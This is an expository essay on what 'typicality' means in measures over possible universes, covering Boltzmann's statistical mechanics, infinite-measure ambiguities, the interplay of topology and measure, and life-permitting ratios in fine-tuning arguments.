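# What "typicality" means in a measure over possible universes, and why an untestable measure is contested

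## A measure over possible universes and the ratios it defines

In cosmology and the philosophy of physics, a claim of typicality says either that most possible universes resemble ours in some respect or that very few do. Carroll (2014) discusses the standard example, the smoothness of the early universe, in *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?*. The cosmic microwave background, radiation from about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, has a temperature of 2.73 kelvin in every direction, to within about one part in 100,000. A "randomly chosen" universe is thought to be much lumpier. Other examples concern the constants of nature. Janssen (2026), in *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse*, compares the tiny value of the cosmological constant (the term in Einstein's equations that makes cosmic expansion accelerate) to a dart that lands 10^-120 centimetres from the centre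 of the board.

Words like "random" and "most" mean little until someone says which universes are being compared and how much of that collection has the feature in question. A measure is a rule that gives sizes to sets of possible universes, and so determines how much of the collection has the feature.

### Possible universes and existing ones

A possible universe is one complete history, or one set of values for the constants, that a theory allows, whether or not it exists. In *Multiverses and physical cosmology*, Ellis, Kirchner and Stoeger (2003) worked out what a description of the whole collection would have to contain. They list the ways universes can differ: the masses and charges of particles, the law of gravity, the kinds and amounts of matter, the geometry of space, and, at a higher level, whether the physics permits complicated molecules and living cells. Each universe follows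 a path through a space of states, and the whole path from initial to final state counts as one member of the collection.

To define a collection of possible universes, a physicist has to decide what to hold fixed. Carroll fixes the laws and constants and varies only the arrangement of matter and energy, while arguments about the cosmological constant vary a constant. This choice can change how typical our universe looks. Ellis and colleagues credit Jean-Philippe Uzan with the remark that a larger collection may make our universe look more special. If general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, holds in every universe in the collection, physicists have only the strength of gravity to measure. Scalar-tensor theories add another field to gravity, and a physicist who includes them must explain why our universe is so close to general relativity. Nobody knows how wide the collection should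 be, and Ellis and colleagues think it very likely that we cannot even imagine all the possibilities.

Physicists use the word "multiverse" for two different things. In *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*, Gibbons and Turok mean the set of all model universes, which are unconnected and only one of which need exist. In most other writing, the multiverse is a physical thing. Janssen, for example, describes a hypothetical region of space and time so vast that the apparent laws of physics differ from one part to another. New "bubble universes" with new values of the constants keep forming inside it. It is clearer to keep "multiverse" for universes or regions that all exist, and to call Gibbons and Turok's collection an ensemble of possible universes.

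Whether the collection of universes exists or is merely conceivable affects what it can explain. If universes with every value of the cosmological constant exist, then some of them contain galaxies, and creatures like us could only turn up in those. Ellis and colleagues argue that a merely conceivable collection cannot provide this explanation, since nobody lives in a universe that does not exist. Only an existing collection raises the factual question of how many universes of each kind there are. Stoeger, Ellis and Kirchner, in *Multiverses and Cosmology*, represent the answer by a function f(m), the number of times that the possible universe m actually occurs. The claim that everything possible exists does not determine this function, because it requires only that f(m) is never zero, and infinitely many functions meet that condition.

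*Possible physical universes* avoids the word "ensemble" because an ensemble ordinarily comes with a probability measure, and it is debatable whether collections of universes have a natural one.

### From sizes to ratios

A measure assigns sizes to sets, and by definition the sizes of sets that don't overlap add up. Length is a measure on the points of a line, and counting is a measure on any collection of separate objects. If a toy theory leaves a single number x free to take any value between 0 and 1, and length is the measure, then the universes with x below 0.001 have size 0.001, those with x above 0.5 have size 0.5, and the two sets together have size 0.501.

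Real theories leave many parameters free. Stoeger and colleagues calculate the size of a small region of possibilities by multiplying together small steps in all the varying parameters, each with a weight. The weights determine how much a change in, say, a particle's mass counts relative to a change in the density of matter, and they can vary across the collection. No natural choice of weights covers all the parameters, which Stoeger and colleagues list as a difficulty.

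Given a measure, the basic ratio is easy to write down. In the notation of Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, S is the whole collection, A_X is the part of it with some property X, and Ω is the measure:

P(X) = Ω(A_X) / Ω(S)

In the toy theory the universes with x below 0.001 make up one thousandth of the whole. Doubling every size would leave the ratio alone, so only relative sizes matter, and if the total is finite one can rescale it to 1, which turns the measure into a probability measure. X is typical when P(X) is very close to 1. A universe with X is special in that respect when P(X) is very close to 0. (Whether this fraction deserves to be called a probability, as the letter P suggests, is a further matter.)

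Conditioning on a requirement means keeping only the universes that meet it and recomputing the fractions. If A is the set of universes that meet the requirement and B is the set with the property of interest, the new ratio is the size of the overlap of A and B divided by the size of A. Carroll uses a ratio of this kind when he finds that only an extremely small fraction of histories with reasonable conditions at late times were smooth early on.

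All of this takes the measure as given, and some physicists doubt that a good one exists. According to *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025), two cosmic histories that differ only in overall spatial scale are physically the same history, and the natural measures that remain after treating them as the same change with time. If that is right, no such measure could permanently fix which states are typical. Carroll uses a measure more modestly, without supposing that anything picked our universe at random. In his view, a universe that looks unnatural in a well-motivated measure is a clue that physics is missing something, but we learn very little from one that looks natural.

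### Why a single universe must be grouped with others

In the toy theory, the universe with x = 0.3 is one point on a line, so it has length zero, as does every other universe in the collection. If zero length alone made a universe special, they would all be equally special.

Carroll's remedy is to coarse-grain, which means grouping universes that share stated large-scale features and comparing the sizes of the groups. Card players do the same with bridge hands. Each of the roughly 635 billion possible hands is equally rare, but thirteen spades looks extraordinary because players sort hands into kinds, and only four hands are all one suit. A cosmologist who calls the state of our universe fine-tuned is claiming that states *like* it have a small total size.

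In Boltzmann's definition, the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the size of its group. By Carroll's figures, the entropy of the observable universe was about 10^88 at early times, is of order 10^103 today, and could be as high as 10^122. The group that contains the early state is therefore smaller than the largest group by a factor of roughly e^(10^122), since subtracting 10^88 from 10^122 barely changes it.

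Carroll notes that people who argue about fine-tuning often overlook that the grouping is a choice. He thinks the choice is usually harmless, because the customary groups contain states that nobody could tell apart by macroscopic observation. But other groupings can mislead. Grouping universes by the exact pattern of hot and cold spots on the sky would make every group minute, so every universe would seem special. If a group were as broad as "contains some matter", nearly any universe would count as typical.

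Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026), in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality*, define another way for a single universe to be typical. A world is typical if it lies outside every set of size zero that a computable procedure can describe, so that no effective description singles it out as an exception. The definition leaves out other sets of size zero because, in the usual continuous case, every world lies inside some such set, and no world would qualify if they all counted. This gives "typical" a precise meaning for one world without any grouping. It also presupposes a computable probability measure, so it doesn't help a cosmologist who has yet to find a measure, or whose measure has no finite total.

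### When the total is infinite

That last situation is common. Even for very simple model universes, perfectly uniform and containing a single field, the measure that physicists derive from Einstein's equations has an infinite total. Schiffrin and Wald divide what can then happen to P(X) into three cases:

- If the universes with X have a finite size, P(X) is 0.
- If the universes without X have a finite size, P(X) is 1.
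- If both sets are infinite, the ratio is infinity over infinity, and the measure alone gives it no value.

The positive whole numbers, with counting as the measure, are an example of all three cases. The fraction of them below a million is 0, the fraction above a million is 1, and the fraction that are even is undefined.

Most people would say that half of the whole numbers are even. One way to justify this is to list the numbers in order of size, find the fraction of evens among the first n, and let n grow. Schiffrin and Wald instead list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. Every whole number still appears exactly once, but the fraction of evens now tends to 1/3. Putting nine odd numbers before each even one would give 1/10. If the list has one odd number, then two even, four odd, eight even and so on, doubling each time, the fraction keeps swinging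 between about 1/3 and 2/3, so the procedure gives no answer.

A rule like this is called a cutoff. It makes an infinite set finite so that a ratio exists, then removes the limit. One can fairly object that 1/2 is correct because order of size is the natural order for whole numbers. Schiffrin and Wald grant that someone could argue this, but they say the argument adds an order that the measure did not contain.

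It is much harder to say what the natural order of universes would be. *Eternal inflation and its implications* uses the same example with the numbers to explain a difficulty in eternal inflation, the hypothesis that a very fast expansion of space always continues somewhere and so keeps producing new universes without limit. *On making predictions in a multiverse* illustrates the problem with an infinite box of red and blue marbles, where the fraction of red ones depends on the order in which the marbles come out. For universes, it is unclear what would correspond to drawing marbles at random.

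This ambiguity has led to a disagreement. Gibbons and Turok calculated the probability that our universe went through inflation, a proposed brief period of very fast expansion early on. They found that it falls off as e^(-3N), where N is the number of times space grew by a factor of e. Realistic models need N of 50 to 60, and at 60 the factor is about 1 in 10^78. Carroll and Tam obtained a probability very close to 1. Both pairs started from the same measure, whose total is infinite because the scale of the universe has no upper limit. They handled the infinity in different ways, which Schiffrin and Wald judge to be about equally natural.

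Stoeger and colleagues argue that infinitely many universes cannot really exist, because an infinite set is unbounded and indeterminate in number, whereas an existing set must be complete and determinate. They admit that many mathematicians and philosophers reject arguments of this type. The weak point is that a collection can be determinate, in that each thing either belongs to it or does not, and still have no last member. The argument also doesn't rule out an infinite ensemble of possible universes, which Stoeger and colleagues consider conceptually unproblematic.

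### Typical universes, typical observers and predictions

"Are we typical?" can ask whether our universe is typical among universes or whether we are typical among observers. Carroll warns that his measure on cosmic histories is completely separate from the measure people look for when they discuss how often different kinds of observers occur in a multiverse. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (Azhar and Butterfield, 2016) repeats the warning.

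A typical observer can live in an untypical universe. For example, if 99 universes in a multiverse of 100 have a thousand observers each and the last has a billion, almost every observer lives in the last one. If only one universe exists, we can still ask whether it is typical of the universes that could have existed, but we can compare ourselves only with other observers in it.

According to *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (Azhar, 2016), a multiverse theory predicts something we could observe only after we choose a measure, condition it, and assume some degree of typicality.

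Choosing a measure includes deciding what to count. Suppose the regions resembling ours are much smaller than the rest. We could count each region once, or cut the large regions into pieces the size of ours and count each piece. Azhar and Butterfield point out that cutting up the large regions would radically change the probabilities. Nothing determines in advance which count is right.

The next step is to decide whether and how to condition, because most of a multiverse probably looks nothing like our surroundings and the unconditioned probability of what we see is likely to be small. We can use no condition (the "bottom-up" approach), keep only regions where observers could exist ("anthropic"), or keep only regions that match everything we have measured except the quantity to be predicted ("top-down"). A condition affects the prediction only if it bears on that quantity, but if it fixes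 the quantity completely, the prediction is circular.

The surviving regions still have a spread of values, and we must assume something about where in that spread we should expect to find ourselves. The principle of mediocrity is the assumption that we are typical members of our reference class, the set we compare ourselves with. Janssen's account of the cosmological constant uses all three steps. In it, most bubble universes have a very large constant. If we keep only those that contain gravitationally bound structures such as galaxies, and assume that ours is typical of them, the predicted value is close to the measured one.

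The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki treat typicality as a hypothesis that could be false. In their example, a theory predicts that intelligent creatures on Jupiter vastly outnumber humans. They argue that it would be a mistake to reject this theory just because we are human. In their view, we test the theory, measure, conditioning and typicality assumption together, so when a prediction fails, any of them may be wrong.

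Azhar uses simplified models of dark matter, the unseen matter that outweighs ordinary matter by about five to one, to show that the typicality assumption makes a measurable difference. He fixes the total amount of dark matter at its observed value, which is top-down conditioning, and asks how many kinds contribute substantially to it. In the simple cases he studied, typicality predicts several kinds, while some forms of atypicality predict one dominant kind. Without conditioning, the predictions tend to reverse. An experiment that found a single dominant kind would therefore fit atypicality under top-down conditioning and typicality under no conditioning.

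## Typical as "true of almost all", and how that differs from probable

The idea that an explanation can rest on what nearly all possibilities have in common comes from Ludwig Boltzmann's work on gases in the late nineteenth century, though Boltzmann did not use the word "typical". Hugh Everett apparently introduced the word to physics in 1957 while trying to justify the probabilities in quantum mechanics, according to Hubert's *The History of Moral Certainty as the Pre-History of Typicality*.

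### Boltzmann's gas

If someone removes a partition that keeps a gas in the left half of a box, the gas spreads through the whole box, and nobody ever sees it gather on the left again. This is puzzling because the laws that govern the molecules allow any motion to run backwards as well as forwards.

Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*, sets out Boltzmann's answer. An exact state of the gas consists of the position and momentum of every molecule, and many exact states look the same to us. The measure of a set of states is its volume in the space of all exact states with the same energy. With twenty molecules, the states that have every molecule in the left half take up 1/2^20 of the volume, about a millionth. With 10^20 molecules, by Goldstein's estimate, all the states in which the gas is visibly uneven take up a fraction of order 10^(-10^20).

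Boltzmann claimed that almost all of the exact states compatible with how the gas looks now, measured by volume, soon lead to an evenly spread gas, which then stays that way for an extremely long time. A few states are exceptions. Josef Loschmidt pointed out that if we reversed every velocity in a gas that had just spread out, it would go back to where it started. Ernst Zermelo added that a gas in a box will almost always return eventually to something like its starting state. Boltzmann accepted that such exceptions exist. He compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of a thousand ones is possible and concludes that his dice must be loaded because he has never seen one.

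### Exceptions smaller than ε

Frigg (2010), in *Why Typicality Does Not Explain the Approach to Equilibrium*, gives the definition that most of this literature uses, which puts a number on how close to 1 the fraction P(X) must be. A property X is typical if

P(X) ≥ 1 − ε

where ε is a small positive number. In other words, the exceptions take up a fraction of at most ε. A single member of the collection is typical, with respect to X, if it has X. A verdict of typicality therefore depends on the collection, the property, the measure and ε, and changing any of them can change it.

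There are 2^1000 possible sequences of 1,000 coin tosses. If every sequence counts equally, all but 0.14% of them have between 45% and 55% heads. This property is therefore typical if ε is one in a hundred, but not quite if ε is one in a thousand. With 100,000 tosses, the exceptions make up less than 10^-200 of the sequences, so the property is typical for either ε.

If we give heads a weight of 0.6 and tails 0.4, and multiply the weights along each sequence, the sequences are the same as before, but only about 0.07% of them, by the new measure, have between 45% and 55% heads. Nearly all have close to 60%. With a weight of 0.51 for heads, 99.5% still fall in the range, so having between 45% and 55% heads remains typical under a small change of measure but not under a large one.

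If a change of measure raises no possibility's share by more than a factor K, then exceptions of size ε can grow to at most Kε. For the gas, the exceptions are so rare that they would remain negligible even if K were a trillion. But a change that looks mild for each part can be enormous for the whole, because it compounds. Changing the weight of heads from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the share of any sequence of a thousand tosses with 600 heads by about 550 million, and a universe has vastly more than a thousand parts. The width of the property matters too. In a million tosses, getting between 49.5% and 50.5% heads is overwhelmingly typical if heads has a weight of 0.5, but overwhelmingly untypical if it has a weight of 0.51.

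To illustrate how small ε should be, Chen and Tumulka (2024), in *Typical Quantum States of the Universe are Observationally Indistinguishable*, cite the mathematician Émile Borel, who argued that an event with a probability of 10^-200 or less will never happen in the history of the universe. Borel meant events specified in advance, since anyone who tosses a coin 1,000 times produces a sequence that had a probability of about 10^-301. Cosmologists find that condition hard to meet because they had already seen the universe before they asked which of its features were special.

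ε also has to shrink as the number of claims grows. If each of n properties fails for a fraction ε of the possibilities, all we can be sure of is that they hold together for a fraction 1 − nε. A thousand properties that are each typical at ε = 0.001 might never all hold at once.

Hubert, in *Reviving Frequentism* (2021), sees no problem with leaving ε vague. We use "tall" and "bald" without exact boundaries, and a vague notion spares us needless detail. This is fair for the gas, where every sensible choice of ε gives the same answer. It is less reassuring when the exceptions make up a tenth of a percent, or when a modest change of measure could make their share ten times larger.

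### Almost all, without exact probabilities

A measure of typicality usually has the mathematical form of a probability measure, but its defenders use very little of that structure. Goldstein holds that all that matters is whether the set of exceptions is small enough to ignore. He thinks it makes no sense to ask what a size of 1/2 really means, and he sees no difference between 1/2 and 3/4. The sizes of separate sets need not even add up. Wilhelm's *Typical* (2019) also argues that typicality is distinct from probability, citing everyday uses of the word. For example, we can say that bobcats typically have short tails without having a number in mind or imagining that anyone drew a bobcat at random. His *The Typical Principle* adds that if a proposition is typically true, given your evidence, you should believe it. Lazarovici's *Typicality as a Way of Reasoning in Physics and Metaphysics*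 (2020) likewise treats typicality as a way of reasoning in its own right.

If only "almost all" matters, many different measures should agree about what is typical. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) makes this claim for absolutely continuous measures, which roughly means measures that give size zero to every set of zero volume. The claim holds when the exceptions have size exactly zero and the measures agree about which sets have size zero. It fails when the exceptions may have a size up to some small positive ε. Both coin measures above give every sequence a positive size, so they agree about which sets have size zero, but they disagree about whether an even split is typical.

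Asking for less than exact probabilities is most attractive when there is only one universe. A probability of 1/3 normally tells us how often to expect something in repeated trials, and nobody can repeat the universe. In 1981 the physicist John Bell asked what use a distribution over hypothetical worlds could be "when we have only one world" (quoted in Goldstein 2013, *The Architecture of Fundamental Physical Theories*). He answered that the hypothetical worlds serve only to define the word "typical". A single world contains many similar experiments, and in a typical world their results show the statistics that quantum theory predicts. Similarly, someone who sees just one sequence of 1,000 coin tosses can still count the heads in it.

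Bell's answer works for things that happen many times within a world. The early universe had its overall entropy only once, so there are no repeated instances to count. For a feature like that, the defender can appeal only to the expectation that our universe is typical.

Critics suspect that this expectation is probability under another name. According to *Foundations of statistical mechanics and the status of the Born rule* (2019), ruling out some initial states as untypical amounts to ruling them out as improbable. The laws allow all of them, and only observation can show which one occurred. Hemmo and Shenker also defend objective probability, even for deterministic theories, in *Probability and typicality in deterministic physics*.

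Goldstein replies, in a passage he wrote with three colleagues, that using a normalised measure does not mean assuming equal probabilities. If almost all systems of some kind have a feature, this suggests that a given one has it too, unless we have reason to expect otherwise. He also recalls Cournot's principle, an old idea that probability theory connects to the real world only through the rule that events of very small probability don't happen, which Borel called the only law of chance.

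The principle narrows the dispute between people who believe in probabilities and people who believe only in typicality. Both need a rule that lets them ignore very small sets, and neither can derive it from the measure. They differ over values that are close to neither zero nor one. For a defender of typicality, the claim that a third of possible universes undergo inflation gives no reason to expect anything. Hubert concedes a related problem, that if probabilities are just typical long-run frequencies, the probability of a single event has no explanation.

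### Why this measure?

Goldstein says a measure should be natural, one that people could have agreed on before considering the phenomenon they wanted to explain. He also wants it to be stationary, meaning that a set of states keeps its size as the states evolve, because what is typical today should still be typical tomorrow. Volume in the space of positions and momenta meets these requirements.

Other measures might pass this test too. Defenders reply that volume is the only measure that stays constant under *every* possible law of motion of the usual kind. Frigg doubts that this is relevant, since our universe has only one law of motion, and asks why we shouldn't judge typicality by some other measure that is constant under that law. He also considers the reply that all reasonable measures would agree anyway. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defends this for a Galton board, where balls bounce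 down through rows of nails, but the argument relies on an infinitely long board with perfectly symmetrical nails, so that the exceptions have size exactly zero. Nobody has shown that the exceptions for a real universe have size zero. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) concludes that constancy over time is the only defensible argument for volume, and doubts that even this argument works for cosmology.

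Pitowsky argues that volume is the natural extension of counting. "Half the marbles are white" is about the number of marbles and doesn't involve drawing one, and he argues that only one measure extends this kind of statement to continuous collections. That would explain why "most" need not mean "probably". But we still have to choose the variables in which to measure volume, and for universes the choice is not obvious.

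Werndl argues in *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (2013) that a set of states should count as typical exactly when it has probability one under every initial distribution of interest, meaning those that describe how systems might actually start out. The proposal suits gases because people prepare them in laboratories and have some idea of how the results vary, though she admits that this knowledge is limited. Nobody prepares universes, so it is unclear which initial distributions would be of interest.

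Some physicists accept the assumption that Goldstein wants to avoid. Barbour, Koslowski and Mercati (2015), in *Entropy and the Typicality of Universes*, study a toy universe of particles that attract one another by Newtonian gravity. They leave overall size out of the description, because nothing outside a universe could serve as a ruler, and the resulting measure has a finite total. They then give all solutions equal probability, because they see no reason to favour any. Their notion of typicality therefore depends on probability, and any objection to assigning probability this way applies to it too.

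### Does typical behaviour explain anything?

Nearly all states of a gas are spread-out ones, but Frigg shows that this alone can't explain why a gas spreads out. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jos Uffink. The entire path that a system follows through its possible states is a thin line with zero volume, so the states off the path are as typical as any can be. Yet the system never leaves the path. Whether a system moves into a large set of states depends on the law of motion. If the molecules were independent springs that never exchanged energy, the great volume of equilibrium states wouldn't bring them to equilibrium.

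Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, reports that Goldstein and a colleague told him they had never meant the simple version. Their argument also requires that the law of motion not be, in Goldstein's phrase, "ridiculously special". Frigg and Werndl later tried to make that condition precise in *Demystifying typicality*. They argue that nearly all the relevant laws of motion carry a gas through almost all its available states, and that under such laws typical initial conditions lead to equilibrium. This explanation is much better than the simple version, but it contains two claims of typicality, one about states and one about laws.

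A second gap arises because the laws work equally well in both directions of time. If almost all the exact states compatible with a half-spread gas become more spread out later, then, by reversing velocities, almost all of them were also more spread out earlier. Reasoning from the present state alone, we should conclude that the gas has just gathered itself together. The usual remedy, from the philosopher David Albert, is to keep only the exact states that began in a low-entropy condition and ask what is typical among those. For the universe as a whole, this assumption about the beginning is called the "past hypothesis".

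The explanation now starts from a beginning that is extremely untypical by Carroll's entropy figures. Philosophers disagree about whether this beginning needs explaining. As *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* recounts, Huw Price argues that we would certainly demand an explanation for an untypical state at the *end* of the universe, so it is a double standard not to demand one for an untypical beginning. Craig Callender answers that an initial condition is a contingent fact, and contingent facts rarely need explaining.

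Goldstein suggests a different solution. Because gravity pulls matter into clumps, clumped states have more entropy than even ones. An even spread of particles at rest therefore has very low entropy, and he calls it arguably the most typical and least contrived starting state possible. But states like it have a tiny volume, so it is not typical in the sense of "true of almost all possibilities". Here "typical" means "simple", and a simple state may well still be a good candidate for a law of nature.

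Barrett and colleagues propose a version of quantum mechanics in which it is a law that only typical worlds are physically possible. Their definition of a typical world rules out every exception that a computable procedure can describe. In an endless series of suitable measurements, the frequencies then match the quantum predictions with certainty, where the usual theory gives only probability one. The gain is smaller for finite experiments, because such a law doesn't forbid any particular finite run. A random infinite sequence remains random if we put a thousand heads in front of it.

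Whether a feature is typical depends as much on the reference class as on the law. Chen and Tumulka note that most quantum states of a universe are in thermal equilibrium and ours is not, so they ask what is typical among only those states compatible with a low-entropy beginning. Their theorem concerns how little we could learn from observation about which of those states is the actual one. Goldstein describes a trade-off in choosing the class. We can be more confident that our system has a feature if it is typical of a narrow class that contains our system, but we understand better why the feature occurs if it is typical of a very wide class, because the details of our system evidently have little to do with it.

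McCoy (2017), in *The implementation, interpretation, and justification of likelihoods in cosmology*, examines how cosmologists use this style of explanation, quoting Gary Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart. They wrote in 1987 that people often explain an observation by showing that it is "generic" in a wide class of models, and feel that anything else needs a special reason. Inflation is the leading example. To argue in this way that inflation explains why space is nearly flat and uniform, one has to show that flat and uniform universes are rare without it, that it typically produces them, and that it isn't rare itself. Each step needs a measure. McCoy argues that cosmologists can't borrow their justification from the physics of gases, where probabilities are connected to frequencies, because a single universe doesn't provide that connection.

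### "Most" and "similar"

Curiel (2018), in *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, identifies a further difficulty with typicality. A typicality claim is, roughly, the claim that *most* universes are *similar* in some respect. "Most" depends on a measure, while "similar" depends on a topology, which specifies which universes count as near each other without assigning anything a size.

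Cosmologists need both notions because observations are never exact. If we measure our universe to be almost perfectly uniform, we know only that it lies near a uniform one, and we want our conclusions to hold for nearby universes too. Cosmologists also use one notion to infer the other, taking a property to be rare if a tiny disturbance destroys it and common if it survives.

Even on an ordinary line, typicality and stability don't imply each other. Irrationality is typical, because the irrational numbers take up the whole length of the line, but it isn't stable, because every irrational number has fractions arbitrarily close to it. To get a stable property that is untypical, we can list all the fractions between 0 and 1 and put an interval of length ε/2 around the first, ε/4 around the second, and so on. A number inside one of these intervals stays inside if we change it slightly, and there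 are such numbers near every point between 0 and 1. But the intervals have a total length of at most ε, so being inside one of them is untypical when ε is small.

On a line, we can notice the mismatch because we have length to check against. This is harder for whole spacetimes. Specifying the geometry of a universe means giving values at infinitely many points, so the space of all such geometries has infinitely many dimensions. Curiel uses a theorem that no useful measure on a space of this kind keeps every set the same size when we shift it, that is, when we add the same small change to every geometry in the set. He wants a measure to keep sizes the same under shifts because they are the sort of disturbance that cosmologists consider.

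The simplest infinite-dimensional spaces illustrate the reason. Suppose a ball of radius 1 contains smaller balls of radius 1/4, one along each perpendicular direction, each centred half a unit from the big ball's centre. The small balls don't touch. In three dimensions there are three of them, and in infinitely many dimensions there are infinitely many. Since they are shifted copies of one another, they must have the same size. If that size is more than zero, the big ball has infinite size. If it is zero, the whole space has size zero, because countably many such small balls can cover it.

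The theorem does not rule out every useful measure, though Curiel sometimes writes as though it did. Measures shaped like a bell curve exist in infinitely many dimensions, and physicists use them to describe random fields. However, each has a centre, and its location has to be justified. These measures are also fragile in the way Curiel worries about, because almost any shift, however small, turns some set of full size into a set of size zero.

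A more promising reply is to stop assigning sizes to sets and define only "almost all". Curiel mentions work by the mathematicians Brian Hunt, Tim Sauer and James Yorke, who call a set negligible if one measure gives size zero to it and to every shifted copy of it. This fits well with the view that typicality needs no exact probabilities. But it doesn't allow for a small positive ε, and it was made for spaces whose members can be added together, whereas the sum of two spacetime geometries need not be a spacetime geometry.

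One could also drop measure and define "typical" by topology, as Frigg does for laws of motion because spaces of functions lack a suitable measure. The two senses can contradict each other. Consider endless sequences of coin tosses, where two sequences are near if they agree for a long time at the start. After any opening stretch, a sequence can continue with enough heads to push its share of heads to 99%, then enough tails to push it down to 1%. Sequences that swing like this forever are typical in the topological sense, but if heads and tails have equal weight, they have measure zero, and the share of heads settles at one half in almost every sequence.

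For spacetimes, there is also the question of which topology to use. Curiel finds faults in both of the standard ones, with examples from the physicist Robert Geroch:

- The compact-open topology compares universes only on bounded regions. A series of universes with an ever sharper spike of curvature, located ever farther away, counts as approaching empty flat space.
- The Whitney topology compares them everywhere at once, and is so strict that merely changing the units of measurement by a continuous amount makes a universe jump. A bump of curvature that fades smoothly to nothing doesn't count as approaching flat space either.

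Geroch conjectured in 1966 that nearly all spatially closed universes contain singularities, places where paths through spacetime end, provided that matter behaves in a certain ordinary way. Later theorems showed that, under some further assumptions, a closed universe can avoid singularities only if it is static. Since a slight disturbance would set a static universe moving, physicists concluded that universes without singularities have "measure zero". Curiel objects that the step from "easily disturbed" to "rare" needs a measure that fits the topology, which the argument doesn't supply, though he does not say that the conclusion is wrong.

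Physicists who want an explicit measure usually restrict themselves to perfectly uniform universes with a single field, which take only a few numbers to describe. But all of these universes are smooth, so a measure over them can't be used to work out how rare smoothness is.

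## Even spreading over the values of the constants

A constant of nature is a single number, so it is much easier to put a measure on its possible values than on whole spacetimes, but justifying that measure is harder. Physicists can measure the strength of electromagnetism very precisely, but they have no theory that assigns weights to the values it might have had instead. People who want to call the actual value special usually spread the weights evenly themselves, relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities we have no reason to rank should get equal weight.

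Most arguments of this kind concern fine-tuning for life, the claim that the universe's ability to support life depends delicately on the form of its laws, the values of some constants and its conditions very early on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this claim as common among physicists. For example, according to Colyvan, Garfield and Priest (2005), in *Problems with the Argument from Fine Tuning*, elements as complex as carbon are stable only if the fine-structure constant (which sets the strength of electromagnetism) and the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's are each within a few percent of their actual values. Barnes (2020), in *A Reasonable Little Question*, lists 31 constants, 25 from particle physics and 6 from cosmology, that we know only by measuring them.

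Much of this literature is about whether fine-tuning is evidence for a God who designed the universe. But people who think the life-permitting values need a special explanation, whether a designer or a multiverse, usually start by arguing that those values were improbable. To do that, they need the ratio of the life-permitting range to the range of possible values.

### The life-permitting ratio

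The ratio is the size of the life-permitting range divided by the size of the possible range. Suppose a constant x allows life when it lies between 1 and 2. If we spread weight evenly over x from 0 to 100, the ratio is 1%. If we spread it evenly over the logarithm of x from 0.01 to 100, every factor of ten gets the same weight. That range spans four factors of ten, and the interval from 1 to 2 covers about 0.3 of one, so the ratio is about 7.5%.

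| Quantity spread evenly | Possible values of x | Share that permits life |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 to 100 | 1% |
| x | 0 to 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| log x | 0.01 to 100 | 7.5% |
| log x | 0.01 to 1,000,000 | 3.8% |
| e^(−x) | 0 upwards, with no limit | 23% |

Each of these numbers depends on several choices, made in roughly this order:

1. Which constants vary and which stay fixed.
2. What counts as permitting life. This sets the top of the fraction, here the range from 1 to 2.
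3. Which variable to use. This accounts for most of the difference between 1% and 7.5%.
4. The limits of the possible range. These account for the difference between 1% and 0.0001%.
5. How to weight the values. The principle of indifference applies only here, after the other choices have fixed most of the answer.

Varying constants one at a time can mislead. Suppose two constants can each lie anywhere from 0 to 100, and life requires only that they differ by less than 0.5. If we hold either one fixed, the other permits life over a range about 1 wide, or 1% of its possible values. Multiplying the two percentages gives one in ten thousand, but the pairs that permit life form a strip covering about 1% of the square of all possible pairs.

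The life-permitting range is itself uncertain. Hincks (2024), in *Does a Fine-Tuned Universe Tell Us Anything About God?*, points out that the white "life-friendly" patches in published diagrams depend on our current knowledge of how nature works. For example, work on nuclear reactions has found other ways for stars to remain stable, which widens the range, though physicists dispute by how much.

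The choice of variable is the hardest to defend. Pruss (2003), in *Fine and Coarse Tuning, Renormalizability and Probabilistic Reasoning*, notes that we can rewrite a law that contains a positive constant K in terms of C = e^(−K), which lies between 0 and 1, without changing the law's predictions. If K permits life between 1 and 2, C does so between about 0.14 and 0.37, which is 23% of its range. With a more contrived variable, K^20 / (K^20 + 1024), the life-permitting values take up 99.8% of the range. Pruss thinks some intuition about the simplicity of laws may help, but he admits that he doesn't know how to solve the problem. Simplicity rules out the contrived variable, but it doesn't settle whether to use a mass, its logarithm or its square, all of which physicists use.

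### When the range has no upper limit

The limit of 100 in the example was arbitrary. If nothing rules out larger values, we should raise it. The ratio then falls towards zero, quickly if we spread evenly over x and slowly if we spread evenly over its logarithm.

McGrew, McGrew and Vestrup (2001), in *Probabilities and the Fine‐Tuning Argument*, argued that with an infinite range there is no probability at all. Pruss sets out the proof. If the spread is even, the constant has the same probability, p, of lying between 0 and 1 as between 1 and 2, between 2 and 3, and so on. These intervals don't overlap and together they cover every possible value, so their probabilities should add up to 1. But the sum is infinite if p is more than zero, and zero if p is zero.

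If any finite part of an infinite total has ratio 0, the life-permitting range is as improbable as anything could be, but so is every other finite range. If life were possible whenever x lay between 10^-10 and 10^10, nobody would be amazed that x permitted life, yet this range also has ratio 0. McGrew and colleagues call this case coarse tuning, and they argue that a method that can't distinguish it from fine-tuning is a bad one.

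Colyvan and colleagues make the same objection and ask what "possible" means here. If it means logically possible, the constant could be any number, and every finite range gets probability zero. If it means possible given the laws and constants as they are, only the actual value is left, and its probability is 1. An argument for fine-tuning needs a range in between, large enough that the life-permitting part has a small probability but not so large that this probability is zero. They suspect that the range would have to be picked by hand to get this result.

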